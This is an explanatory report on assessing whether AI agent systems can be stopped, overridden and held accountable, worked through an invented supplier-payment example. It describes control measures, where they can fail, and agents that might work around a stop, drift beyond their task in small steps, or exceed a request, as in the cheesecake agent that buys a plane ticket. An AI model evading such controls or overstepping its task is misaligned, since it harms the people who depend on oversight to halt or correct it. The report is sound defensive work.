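# Assessing whether an AI agent system is ready to run: stopping it, overriding it, and knowing who answers for it

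## What a readiness assessment of an AI agent checks

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as filing an expense claim or paying a supplier, instead of only producing text. A readiness assessment checks, before release and at intervals afterwards, whether a particular agent may run with a particular degree of autonomy. It covers whether the agent does its job well, whether people can stop or overrule it when it doesn't, and who answers for the damage.

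*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools. The agent repeatedly plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts. Ordinary software follows steps a programmer wrote, but an agent can choose steps nobody scripted. For example, if a company's expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may propose fetching the expense policy before it tries again. An assessor therefore cannot review a complete list of the agent's future actions and must rely heavily on the controls around it.

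### One payment, from request to execution

The payments example is an invented system in which agents pay a company's supplier invoices. When an invoice for 2,000 euros arrives, the orchestrator, the agent or program that hands out work to other agents, assigns it to one of four sub-agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent has started, or that takes its work from another agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this arrangement of orchestrator and sub-agents the supervisor pattern.

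The harness is the ordinary software around the sub-agent's model that passes it information and executes the actions it requests. The harness assembles a text from the standing instructions, the invoice, the record of earlier steps and a list of tools. Tools are functions the harness can run at the model's request, and here one looks up purchase orders and another sends payments through the bank's interface. The model processes the text and outputs a structured request to send 2,000 euros to a specific account for this invoice. The request is only text, so no money has moved yet.

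The harness now checks the request against its permission rules. It may reject a payment to an unknown account, or hold a large one until a person approves it. If the request passes, the harness calls the bank's interface with a credential, a secret key or token that the bank accepts as proof of the company's authority to pay. The bank makes the payment and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the record and runs the model again for the next step.

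*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report (Liu, 2026), divides an agent system into eight layers, from the choice of model up to the channels through which people start, watch and interrupt the agent. Permission rules, the reach of credentials, the limits on sub-agents and the operator's override all sit outside the model. Liu concludes that an evaluation should test the model and its harness together, and cites WildClawBench, a benchmark that varies the harness while keeping the tasks and files the same. Results on the same task can differ when only the harness changes, so an assessor can learn little about a deployed agent from a good test result for its model in a different harness.

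The meaning of "harness" varies. Anthropic uses it only for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, and counts the tools and the environment separately. Anyone reading a supplier's safety documents should check which meaning the supplier uses before concluding that the documents cover the payment tool.

### Interruptibility, override, oversight and accountability

An AI system is interruptible if authorised people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse its actions at any point, and the system cannot tamper with their means of doing so. Pausing holds the work so that it can resume. Redirecting changes the task while the system runs. Reversing undoes effects that have already reached the outside world, which an off-switch alone cannot do.

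*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an agent that someone shuts down while it is arranging a five-person meeting, when it has sent only two invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that may never take place. The paper suggests that the agent prepare a fallback before it acts, such as a script that would notify the two invitees. Such a fallback aims to leave the halted system in a safe state, meaning that it does no further harm and people can resume or undo its work.

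An override is a command that replaces or cancels the system's own decision, whether or not the system keeps running. For example, a clerk who cancels one payment and lets the other invoices proceed has overridden the system without stopping it. Human oversight is a broader term for any arrangement in which people watch, review or approve what a system does. Reading yesterday's log counts as oversight, even though it gives the reader no way to stop the system. Accountability concerns which people and organisations control, authorise, watch and answer for each part of the system. The record of those assignments is the chain of accountability.

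A system can have some of these properties and lack others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, says that users of the most autonomous kind of agent can only read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Such an agent has a stop and a form of oversight, but it has no override, because the user cannot change one decision and let the rest go ahead. It also lacks interruptibility, because the user cannot pause, redirect or reverse anything. Having an off-switch does not determine who is responsible for a mistake.

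Shavit and colleagues illustrate that last difficulty with a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made the system more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the agent from buying things, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one human entity, meaning a person, a company or another legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes.

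A developer builds the model or the agent on top of it, and different companies often build the two. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The operator is the person who watches the running system and can intervene. One company may fill several of these roles.

### Levels of autonomy

How much control people need over an agent depends on how much they have delegated to it, which IMDA divides into action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is how freely it can choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An agent that runs a calculator in the background without supervision has high autonomy and a tiny action-space. An agent with many tools that has to ask before using each of them has low autonomy and a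 large action-space.

The essay on levels of autonomy treats autonomy as a design choice, meaning that a developer can give the same model, with the same tools, more or less of it. The essay defines its five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | User's means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans; the agent acts on request | Full control of the workflow |
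| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel | Edit the plan, take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with regular questions to the user | Give feedback, pause, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent, which turns to the user only when blocked or for sign-off | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read logs, press the off-switch |

The user's control decreases towards the bottom of the table, where an error can continue longest before anyone intervenes. The essay describes the user's controls, but a deployer can keep others. For example, the agent's operator might be able to pause it and cancel individual payments, while the employee who submitted the invoices can only watch.

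*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At successively higher levels, it determines which branch the program takes, then which tool it uses and with what inputs, then whether it continues. At the highest level, the model writes new code and the system runs it. The paper argues that nobody should build agents at this highest level, because complete freedom to create and run code could allow a system to override human control. The Knight Institute essay is more permissive about its own fifth level, accepting that careful development may be justified in a closed environment and that a user's intervention can sometimes make the result worse.

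The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since the two scales measure different things. An agent that writes code may have to wait for approval at every step, and an agent with one fixed tool may run with nobody watching. An assessor needs both scales, because the user's role indicates how soon a person could notice an error, and how much the model controls the program indicates how many ways around a restriction the agent might have.

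### Two things called a readiness assessment

Many products called readiness assessments examine an organisation. *Agentic AI Readiness Assessment* (2026), from the data research and training company TDWI, scores a firm on five dimensions, including its data, engineering and governance, and places it at one of five stages from "Not Ready" to "Ready to Operationalize". The firm need not have any agents. PwC's *Assess AI maturity and prioritize enterprise transformation* describes a questionnaire with more than 285 questions in 12 domains. Clients can ask PwC to review any recommendation, which begins an advisory engagement. PwC calls this a "downstream pipeline mechanism". Deloitte's *Preparing digital channels for agentic AI evolution* describes a similar service for websites, apps and other digital channels, intended to find gaps and direct investment.

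Such questionnaires can reveal that a firm has no monitoring staff and no inventory of its credentials, and so will struggle to control any agent. But the score describes the firm, not the individual agent, so a firm could reach the top stage and still release an agent whose stop mechanism nobody has ever tested.

The other kind of assessment authorises one system for one use, and is the one relevant to stopping, overriding and answering for an agent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) sets out a written profile for each deployment. The profile lists permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, the controls that enforce those limits, the evidence required for release, the accountable owners and the events that trigger a new authorisation. The same agent technology needs a separate profile for each workflow. An orchestrator and its sub-agents count as one system, since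 sub-agents that each pass inspection can still breach policy together, and an orchestrator cannot delegate authority it does not hold.

A document's title does not always show whether it assesses an organisation or a particular system. Saxena wrote *Agentic AI Readiness Checklist for Enterprise Teams* for organisations, but most of its questions concern a particular system before it operates autonomously: who is accountable for its actions, which actions need approval or override, and whether anyone has documented and tested the shutdown mechanism. The Knight Institute essay proposes a narrower assessment, in which an outside body issues a certificate that caps an agent's level of autonomy. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so adding a tool would require renewal.

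In OpenAI's 2023 paper, Shavit and colleagues already wrote that the deployer or the user should assess whether an agent suits the intended task. They called the ability to turn an agent off crude but critical, and wanted it to extend to every sub-agent the agent had started. They asked what would count as "sufficient" evaluation but didn't settle it, and they had no strong recommendation on how to structure accountability.

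By 2026 governments and industry bodies were writing procedures for assessing agents. Singapore's ministry for digital development announced the country's framework in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added controls, logging and monitoring to the list of an agent's core components. The World Economic Forum's playbook, also from May, requires a named owner for each decision to extend an agent's authority or accept its risks. These documents are based on workshops, interviews and company feedback, which are good evidence of what practitioners find workable but weak evidence that systems assessed this way fail less often. The World Economic Forum describes its profile as an early contribution towards a standard.

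### The payments example in numbers, and the assessor's questions

In the invented payments example, each of the four sub-agents makes 6 payments a minute, and the average payment is 2,000 euros. Together they move 48,000 euros a minute in 24 payments, one every 2.5 seconds. Nobody can read an invoice carefully in 2.5 seconds, so a single operator cannot approve every payment. Two of the arrangements IMDA describes remain practical: requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, or requiring no approval and auditing afterwards.

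The deployer's only requirement is that no payment may leave more than 60 seconds after someone orders a stop. At the normal rate, a system that only just meets this requirement could still send 24 payments, worth 48,000 euros, after the order. The requirement also doesn't cover the time before the order. Stop time runs from the first harmful action to the last, and includes the time taken to detect the problem, decide to stop, send the command and complete actions already under way. If the sub-agents pay forged invoices for ten minutes before anyone orders a stop, they will have sent 480,000 euros before the 60 seconds begin.

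To decide whether this system may run, an assessor has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. What must a stop achieve, how fast, and what is the safe state for payments that are half complete?
2. At which point between the model's output and the bank does the stop take effect?
3. Does it reach the orchestrator, all four sub-agents and any further agent that they have started?
4. Will the agents accept the stop, or might they work around it?
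5. What do the override rules lay down about who may stop the system, who may restart it, and whose command wins when two conflict?
6. Will the people on duty notice the problem and use the stop in time?
7. Which developer, supplier, operator or manager answers for each part of the system?
8. What does the law require of the deployer and the developers?
9. Has anyone tested the stop on the complete system, at its full rate of payments?
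10. Given the answers, may the system run, with how much autonomy, and until what date?

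## Specifying what a stop must achieve

An assessor cannot test the statement "the agents can be switched off" because it doesn't specify what should trigger the stop, how quickly it must happen, or what state the system should end up in. The statement would be true of a payments system that sends another hundred payments after the operator presses the button, and of one that halts at once but loses its record of which invoices it has paid.

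*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework for governing agents, proposes treating a stop like a service-level agreement, the part of a contract in which a supplier commits to measurable performance. The agreement sets a maximum time to halt, a probability that the intervention succeeds and the conditions for recovery. In the paper's example, a hospital agent tries to open patient records without consent, and the system must halt the attempt within 200 milliseconds with at least 99.9% reliability. These figures are only illustrative, because the paper gives a plan for validating the framework but no results. A deployer who adopted the 99.9% target would need about 3,000 stops in a row without a failure to support it with 95% confidence. The plan has 50 to 100 test scenarios, and 100 stops without a failure would support only about 97% reliability at the same confidence level.

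How quickly and reliably a system must stop is easier to specify than the state it should end up in. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a "safe state", but Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act never defines the term.

### When halting is dangerous

Perez, a law professor, compares stopping an agent with stopping an escalator, a process plant and a railway. The escalator is the easiest case because anyone nearby can see a trapped rider, and pressing the button usually makes everyone safer. But an abrupt stop can throw riders off balance, so engineers devised a "glide stop" for ordinary halts that slows the steps over about a metre and a half.

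A process plant, such as a refinery, holds material that is hot, pressurised or reacting. Cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release the operator wanted to prevent. Engineers therefore fix the order of the shutdown in advance, and sensors and valves carry it out automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state, so a failed controller doesn't leave the reaction running.

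On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. On modern trains, an alarm pulled by a passenger between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. The driver can then stop at once or continue to a platform where people can get out.

A stopped train can start moving again. In July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. The lead locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. That left no running locomotive to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure a stopped train.

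These difficulties can occur together in an agent. As Perez notes, a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them. Unlike a train or refinery, the agent may also work around the stop. In the payments example, ending the sub-agents' programs while the bank still holds a batch of payments scheduled for the evening would be like parking the oil train on the slope, because the payments could still go out.

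Agents that only handle documents and payments are easier to halt than a refinery in one respect, because most of their work can wait. A supplier rarely suffers if an invoice stays unpaid for another hour. An agent that controls a power supply or supports doctors during treatment is more like a refinery. The assessor should therefore ask what the agent keeps under control while it runs, and who will take over that work when it halts.

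### Stop categories for an agent in the middle of a task

Machine builders already have a vocabulary for different ways of stopping. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the equipment manufacturer JVL reproduces in one of its manuals:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, and then removes the power.
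- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The difference matters most when a machine is moving. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm may leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm continues along its path until it stops, and only then loses power.

These categories apply to machinery, so a counterpart for software is an analogy. The closest thing an agent has to power is its ability to act, which depends on a running program and working credentials. Suppose that a sub-agent has just sent a request for 2,000 euros to the bank and is waiting for the confirmation:

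- In a category 0 stop, the deployer ends the program and revokes the credential at once. The bank may have made the payment, but the company's record doesn't show it. If someone restarts the system from that record, it may pay the invoice again.
- In a category 1 stop, the harness starts no new payments, waits briefly for the bank's answer, records it and then revokes the credential.
- In a category 2 stop, the harness holds new payments but keeps the programs, the record of the work and the credential ready, so that the sub-agents can continue later.

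Unique payment references partly solve the category 0 problem. If each payment carries one and the bank rejects repeats, the agent cannot pay the same invoice twice after a restart. Staff can then ask the bank what happened to any payment whose status is uncertain.

JVL explains that IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, and that a risk assessment determines which. By analogy, pausing an agent is not enough in an emergency, because an agent with a live credential can still make payments if the pause fails.

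The companion standard, ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger an emergency stop and that the stop override all other functions without disabling protective ones, such as fire suppression. The stop must last until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. Some auxiliary equipment, such as a magnetic clamp that holds a workpiece, may have to keep running. An agent's logs and its connection for checking payments with the bank may likewise have to stay on, because people need both to find out what happened.

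ISO also requires an emergency stop to be designed so that the person deciding whether to press the button doesn't have to consider the effects. Few agent systems would meet this requirement unless they were built to. If an emergency stop could leave hundreds of invoices in an unknown state, the operator has good reason to hesitate, and hesitating lengthens the stop time. The designer has to deal with those consequences beforehand.

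For the payments system, a sensible default is a category 1 stop with a deadline. The harness gets a few seconds to collect outstanding answers from the bank, and then the credential stops working whether or not the harness has finished. Operating systems offer a similar pair of commands, one that requests that a program close and one that ends it immediately. If people suspect the harness itself, they should use category 0 instead. Universal Robots likewise uses category 0 when the safety-related parts of the robot's control system develop a fault.

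Under ISO's emergency stop standard, an emergency stop supplements other safeguards and cannot replace them, so a deployer who can stop agents quickly still needs a permission rule that prevents them from paying unknown accounts. The standard also excludes machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A stop is similarly of little use for an agent that can do all its damage in one action, such as publishing a confidential file. That agent needs a control that applies before it acts.

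### Graded responses

Most suspicious events don't justify an emergency stop. Khan and colleagues propose a "containment ladder" that begins with limiting the rate of individual tool calls. The next steps are pausing the agent, isolating it from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, using a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. An assessor should look for all of these responses, as well as ways to redirect the agent and reverse its actions.

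| Response | In the payments system | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The harness allows 2 payments a minute instead of 24 | The pattern is odd, each payment looks valid, and people need time to look |
| Pause | The harness holds new payments and keeps the work | A person can settle the doubt soon, and delay costs little |
| Redirect | The sub-agents match invoices to orders but cannot pay | Part of the work remains safe and useful |
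| Isolate | The harness cuts one sub-agent off from the bank and the other agents | People know where the fault is, or fear that it will spread |
| Terminate | The deployer ends all the agents and revokes their credentials | Harm is under way, or nobody knows which parts to trust |
| Reverse | Staff recall payments and correct records | The harmful actions have ended and people know which they were |

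Redirecting an agent with a new instruction works only if the agent follows it, so the harness should also remove the payment tool. Khan and colleagues describe this kind of restriction for a clinical agent that tries to open records of patients outside its assigned list. The agent can still summarise the charts it is allowed to use but can no longer issue new queries or alter data. In Perez's example from road safety, a recall of two million Teslas consisted of a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road.

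It is safer to start with the response that would limit the loss if the suspicion were correct, and relax it as the facts become clear, than to start at the bottom of the ladder and climb. In the payments example, each minute spent finding out that a mild response has failed can cost 48,000 euros. Pausing for ten minutes delays 240 payments, most of which can wait, but money sent to a forger may be gone for good. The balance would be different for an agent whose work cannot wait, such as the clinical one.

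The irreversible kill switch at the top of the ladder also fits badly with ISO's rule, because an operator would have good reason to weigh the effects before using it. It can be useful for an agent that nobody intends to run again. For the payments system, the emergency button should end the agents' ability to pay but preserve their records. Perez warns that even cutting the electricity may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and that it does not undo earlier effects in the outside world.

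### What people can undo

Perez uses the term "blind spot of stop" for the effects that remain after any halt, such as messages, orders, payments and changes to records. An assessor should sort an agent's actions by what people can do about them afterwards.

Some actions are reversible, meaning that people can restore the earlier state. A database that keeps old versions allows this, and so does a queue of payments that the bank hasn't yet received. People can only compensate for other actions, by taking a new action that offsets the first. A supplier can refund a duplicate payment, but the company has to ask, wait and perhaps pay a fee. The script in Shavit and colleagues' meeting example also compensates, since the invitees have already read the invitation. Compensation becomes harder when several agents have built on one another's work. People can neither reverse nor offset some actions,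 such as revealing a trade secret to a competitor.

An action can move from one group to another as time passes. A payment to a forged account is reversible while it waits in the company's queue. Once the bank has sent it, the company depends on the receiving bank to freeze the money, and once the fraudster has withdrawn it, there may be nothing left to recover. A deployer can keep the agent's actions reversible for longer by delaying them. If the harness holds each payment for ten minutes before sending it, a person who orders a stop within that time can cancel the payment at almost no cost, provided the stop also freezes the queue.

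Reversal needs its own safeguards, because automatically recalling every payment from the past hour would also take money back from honest suppliers. Khan and colleagues recommend quarantining any tool, data source or output linked to a suspected incident until someone has validated it. In the payments system, staff would list the suspect payments, check them against the bank's records and recall only the bad ones.

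### How much harm gets through before the stop

An assessor can estimate the damage that a stop will allow from three quantities:

exposure = rate × harm per action × stop time

The formula assumes the agents act at a constant rate and each action does the same harm. The total harm during the stop time is then the action rate multiplied by the harm per action and the stop time. In the invented payments example, suppose every invoice is forged. People need 5 minutes to detect the problem and 3 minutes to decide on a stop, and the stop takes effect half a minute later.

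| Stage | Minutes | Payments | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 | 120 | 240,000 |
| Decide | 3 | 72 | 144,000 |
| Take effect | 0.5 | 12 | 24,000 |
| Total | 8.5 | 204 | 408,000 |

This system meets the deployer's 60-second requirement with 30 seconds to spare, but it still loses 408,000 euros. An off-switch with no delay would save only 24,000 euros of that, about 6%, because people spend most of the stop time noticing the problem and deciding whether to stop the system.

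The formula can also be used to calculate the maximum stop time from an acceptable loss. If the company can afford to lose 50,000 euros, dividing by 48,000 euros a minute gives about 63 seconds. People who need eight minutes to detect and decide cannot meet that limit. Alternatively, the company can accept the stop time of 8.5 minutes and limit the rate to just under three payments a minute. Perez describes the same choice on railways, where physics determines the distance a train needs to stop and regulators respond with speed limits. A third option is the ten-minute hold, which is longer than the stop time, so a stop would catch every forged payment before it left.

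An automatic cap removes the slow human stages. If the harness refuses further payments once the total reaches 50,000 euros, the cap trips after 25 payments, in about 63 seconds. But the total cannot include every payment, because legitimate payments also reach 50,000 euros every 63 seconds and would keep tripping the cap. It has to count something that is rare in normal work but common in the failure.

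Suppose one in a hundred normal payments goes to an account the company has never paid before. That is about 14 payments an hour, worth 28,800 euros, so an hourly cap of 50,000 euros on first-time accounts leaves some room for legitimate payments. If forged invoices then send every payment to new accounts, the cap trips after at most 25 payments. A fraudster could avoid tripping it by taking a smaller amount every hour, so the deployer also needs a daily limit. The cap also misses duplicate payments to existing suppliers, which need a separate check.

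Running totals help with a failure that Perez calls the drifting assistant, in which an agent moves beyond its task in small steps, none of which would justify a stop on its own. Perez also cites an experiment in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. Detection before the first harmful action could reduce exposure to zero, but a deployer would also need to know how often false alarms halt legitimate work.

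The assumptions behind the formula can make its estimate too high or too low. If only one of the four sub-agents is at fault, the exposure falls to 102,000 euros. If the forged invoices are for 20,000 euros each, it rises to more than 4 million, so an assessor should also calculate with the largest payment that the permission rules allow. The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the last harmful action. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and people go without water for days.

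### A requirement for the payments system

A usable requirement specifies the trigger, the safe state, the time limit and which actions may still finish after the stop begins. Letting some actions finish can be safer than cutting them off. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing", as Perez recounts.

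For payments, the requirement should limit how many go out after a stop is ordered, as well as how long the stop takes. With only a 60-second limit, adding four more sub-agents would raise the number of payments that could go out from 24 to 48. A limit of 12 payments, the number that go out in the 30 seconds the stop now takes, would stay the same as the system grows.

The deployer of the invented system could write:

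1. **Trigger.** The stop begins when an authorised person orders it, or when payments to first-time accounts reach 50,000 euros within an hour.
2. **Safe state.** The bank no longer accepts the agents' credential, and no scheduled payment remains active. The record marks every invoice as paid, unpaid or uncertain, and logging continues. The system stays stopped until an authorised person resets it, and the reset does not restart payments.
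3. **Time limit.** No payment leaves more than 60 seconds after a person's order. When the cap trips, the harness sends no further payment.
4. **Permitted leftovers.** At most 12 payments may leave after a person's order, and the harness lists each of them for staff to check with the bank.

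## Choosing where in the system the stop acts

The requirement for the payments system specifies what a stop must achieve, but not where it takes effect. A payment passes from the model through the harness to the bank, and several parties could interrupt it on the way. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the places where a stop can act "intervention levels". Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. An owner need not have developed the technology. The bank, for example, did not help build the payment agents, but it can refuse their credential.

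A stop can be narrow or broad. The owner of a network could block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and the owner of a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. People then need to know where the incident originates, who owns the switch, how to reach them and how to verify that the stop worked. A combination of measures is often necessary. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent and concludes that halting it at only one of them does not stop the whole system.

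### Between the model and the bank

The simplest stop is an instruction to the model. An operator types "stop all payments" and relies on the model to comply. Requests the model has already made still go ahead. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study of an open-source agent that people direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp, warns that such instructions can be bypassed or "forgotten". An instruction is still useful for finishing in an orderly way, because the agent can write up what it has left undone.

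The harness can stop executing the model's requests whether or not the model cooperates. To trigger the stop, the deployer sets a flag that the harness checks before each action. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), an engineer's blog post, estimates that a flag held in the program's memory takes effect within milliseconds to a few seconds, while a flag that a fleet of agents checks periodically takes seconds to a minute.

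However, a harness may not stop everything it appears to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, which are ready-made software for building harnesses, and none reliably blocked actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout. In five, if the model requested two actions in the same step and one was waiting for approval, the other went ahead during the pause. The sixth reviews actions only after they have run. In the payments system, a second payment could go out while the operator's screen shows "paused". Khan also found that some frameworks repeated an action when they resumed, which could pay an invoice twice.

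When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, the stop failed to block actions in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models requested changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. A harness could therefore work well for months and still fail when an unusual task, or hostile text in an invoice, leads the model to request several actions at once.

A gateway is a separate program between the harness and the tools. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on shared servers, calls this boundary the most important point of control, because a request becomes an action there. The gateway has to check the details of a request as well as the name of the tool. For example, a command that sets how many copies of a program run is routine at most values, but shuts the program down at zero.

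Khan built such a gateway, and it blocked every violation he had measured while adding about a millisecond to each change the agent made. This result holds only if every action passes through the gateway. *KedgeFlow* (2026) proposes ensuring this by keeping the credentials in the gateway and giving the agent a signed permission for one exact request. For example, an agent that makes payments does not hold the bank's key, so it cannot pay without going through the gateway.

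Revoking the credential moves the stop to the bank, which then rejects the agent's requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. But the bank will keep accepting a copy of the credential until the bank receives the revocation. IMDA recommends short-lived credentials that an intermediary adds to each request, so the agent never holds the real key. A credential that expires after five minutes stops working even if the revocation never arrives.

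Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that blocks the credentials an agent needs. The vendor claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A deployer should first check that the product covers every credential, because the agent could still use any left unblocked.

### The host, the network and the model provider

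The deployer or its cloud company can take seconds to shut down the host, which is the machine or closed-off environment (sandbox) where the harness runs. But as Perez points out, someone can restart the program elsewhere, and requests it has already sent continue. IMDA advises rebuilding a compromised agent from a clean copy instead of restarting it, because hostile instructions in its long-term memory can survive a restart.

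Blocking the network leaves the program running but unable to reach the bank. IMDA recommends sending all outbound traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that controls which services the agent may contact and how often. A broad block also cuts off monitoring and the connection staff need to check payments, so the deployer should keep a separate route for both.

The model provider can stop answering the agent's requests. This prevents new decisions, but the harness keeps running and may still carry out earlier ones. If the deployer has set up a backup model from another company, the agents may not stop at all. Blocking one customer's access is fairly precise, but a provider cannot always be so selective. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew the models from everyone.

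### Off-switches in the chips

A stop can also act on the hardware, which is below all of these. Whoever controls the building can easily cut the power, but some researchers want a switch inside the AI chips, which would work wherever the chips were.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each chip. They work as a dead man's switch, which stops a machine unless someone keeps signalling that it may run. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location. It works as follows:

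1. Each block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
4. Each computation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops performing a small but essential function, such as directing data within the chip.

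An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they perform. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

The length of the licence determines how fast the switch works and how long the chips can keep working through an outage. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt legitimate work, but a chip could then run for days after the authoriser stopped renewing its licence. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests a signal every minute. That would stop chips much sooner, but a brief network fault could halt a data centre. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and losing every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently.

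Petrie's switch is only a design. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists it among mechanisms that still need research and have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread use. The switch also faces political obstacles. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, objected to earlier proposals because they would raise chipmakers' costs and make users fear that the US government could shut down their computing unilaterally. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve the use of the keys, which would reduce that fear but not the cost.

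Even if the switch were finished, it would be the wrong way to stop one faulty payment agent. Petrie designed it to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, and the chip that runs the agent's model may also serve many other customers.

### The places compared

The speeds below are rough, and an assessor should replace them with measurements from the actual system.

| Place | How it halts the agent | Who controls it | Speed | What can continue | What else it disrupts |
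|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A message tells the model to stop | Anyone who can instruct the agent | Seconds to minutes, if the model complies | Earlier requests; everything if the model doesn't comply | Very little |
| Harness | It stops executing requests | Deployer | Milliseconds to a minute | Parallel actions and calls under way | Other agents on the same harness |
| Gateway | It holds or refuses each request | Deployer | Milliseconds to seconds | The agent's program; actions already passed on; routes around the gateway | Other agents using the gateway |
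| Credentials | The receiving service rejects the agent | Deployer, or a service such as the bank | Seconds to minutes, or at expiry | The agent's program; accepted orders; other credentials | Programs that share the credential |
| Host or sandbox | The machine or program shuts down | Deployer or cloud company | Seconds | Requests already sent; copies elsewhere | Other programs on the host; unsaved records |
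| Network | A firewall or proxy blocks connections | Deployer or network operator | Seconds to minutes | The agent's program; copies outside the block | Monitoring and other traffic |
| Model provider | The model stops answering | Provider | Minutes to hours | The harness; calls under way; backup models | The customer's other work, or all customers |
| Chips | They stop without a valid licence | Licence issuer | Up to days in Petrie's design, which nobody has built | Orders already sent; models on other chips | All work on those chips |

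Stops lower in the table depend less on the agent's own software but usually disrupt more unrelated work. Stopping the agent at the gateway and the credentials is a good compromise for agents that act through a few known services. An agent that can write and run its own code has more routes to the outside world, so its deployer may need to control the host and network as well.

### Keeping the stop outside the agent's reasoning

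Several frameworks recommend a stop that the agent cannot influence. IMDA wants the kill switch, the outbound network rules and the logging to run on a separate control plane that the agent cannot access. A control plane is the part of a system that sets and enforces rules for the part doing the work.

By default, OpenClaw has the same privileges as the user account that installed it, so it can read any file that the user can, including stored keys. If the stop were a setting in one of those files, the agent might change it by mistake or because of a hostile message, and an attacker who took over the agent could change it deliberately. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw.

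In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise ask developers to build the stop as a system-level privilege outside the agent's reasoning. They cite Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system, which forbid agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a program. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* also places the switch outside the harness.

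Most of this is expert advice, but Khan's measurements support part of it. No agent in his framework tests was trying to resist a stop, but the frameworks' own controls still let actions through. A separate stop therefore protects against ordinary software faults as well as an agent that works around its restrictions.

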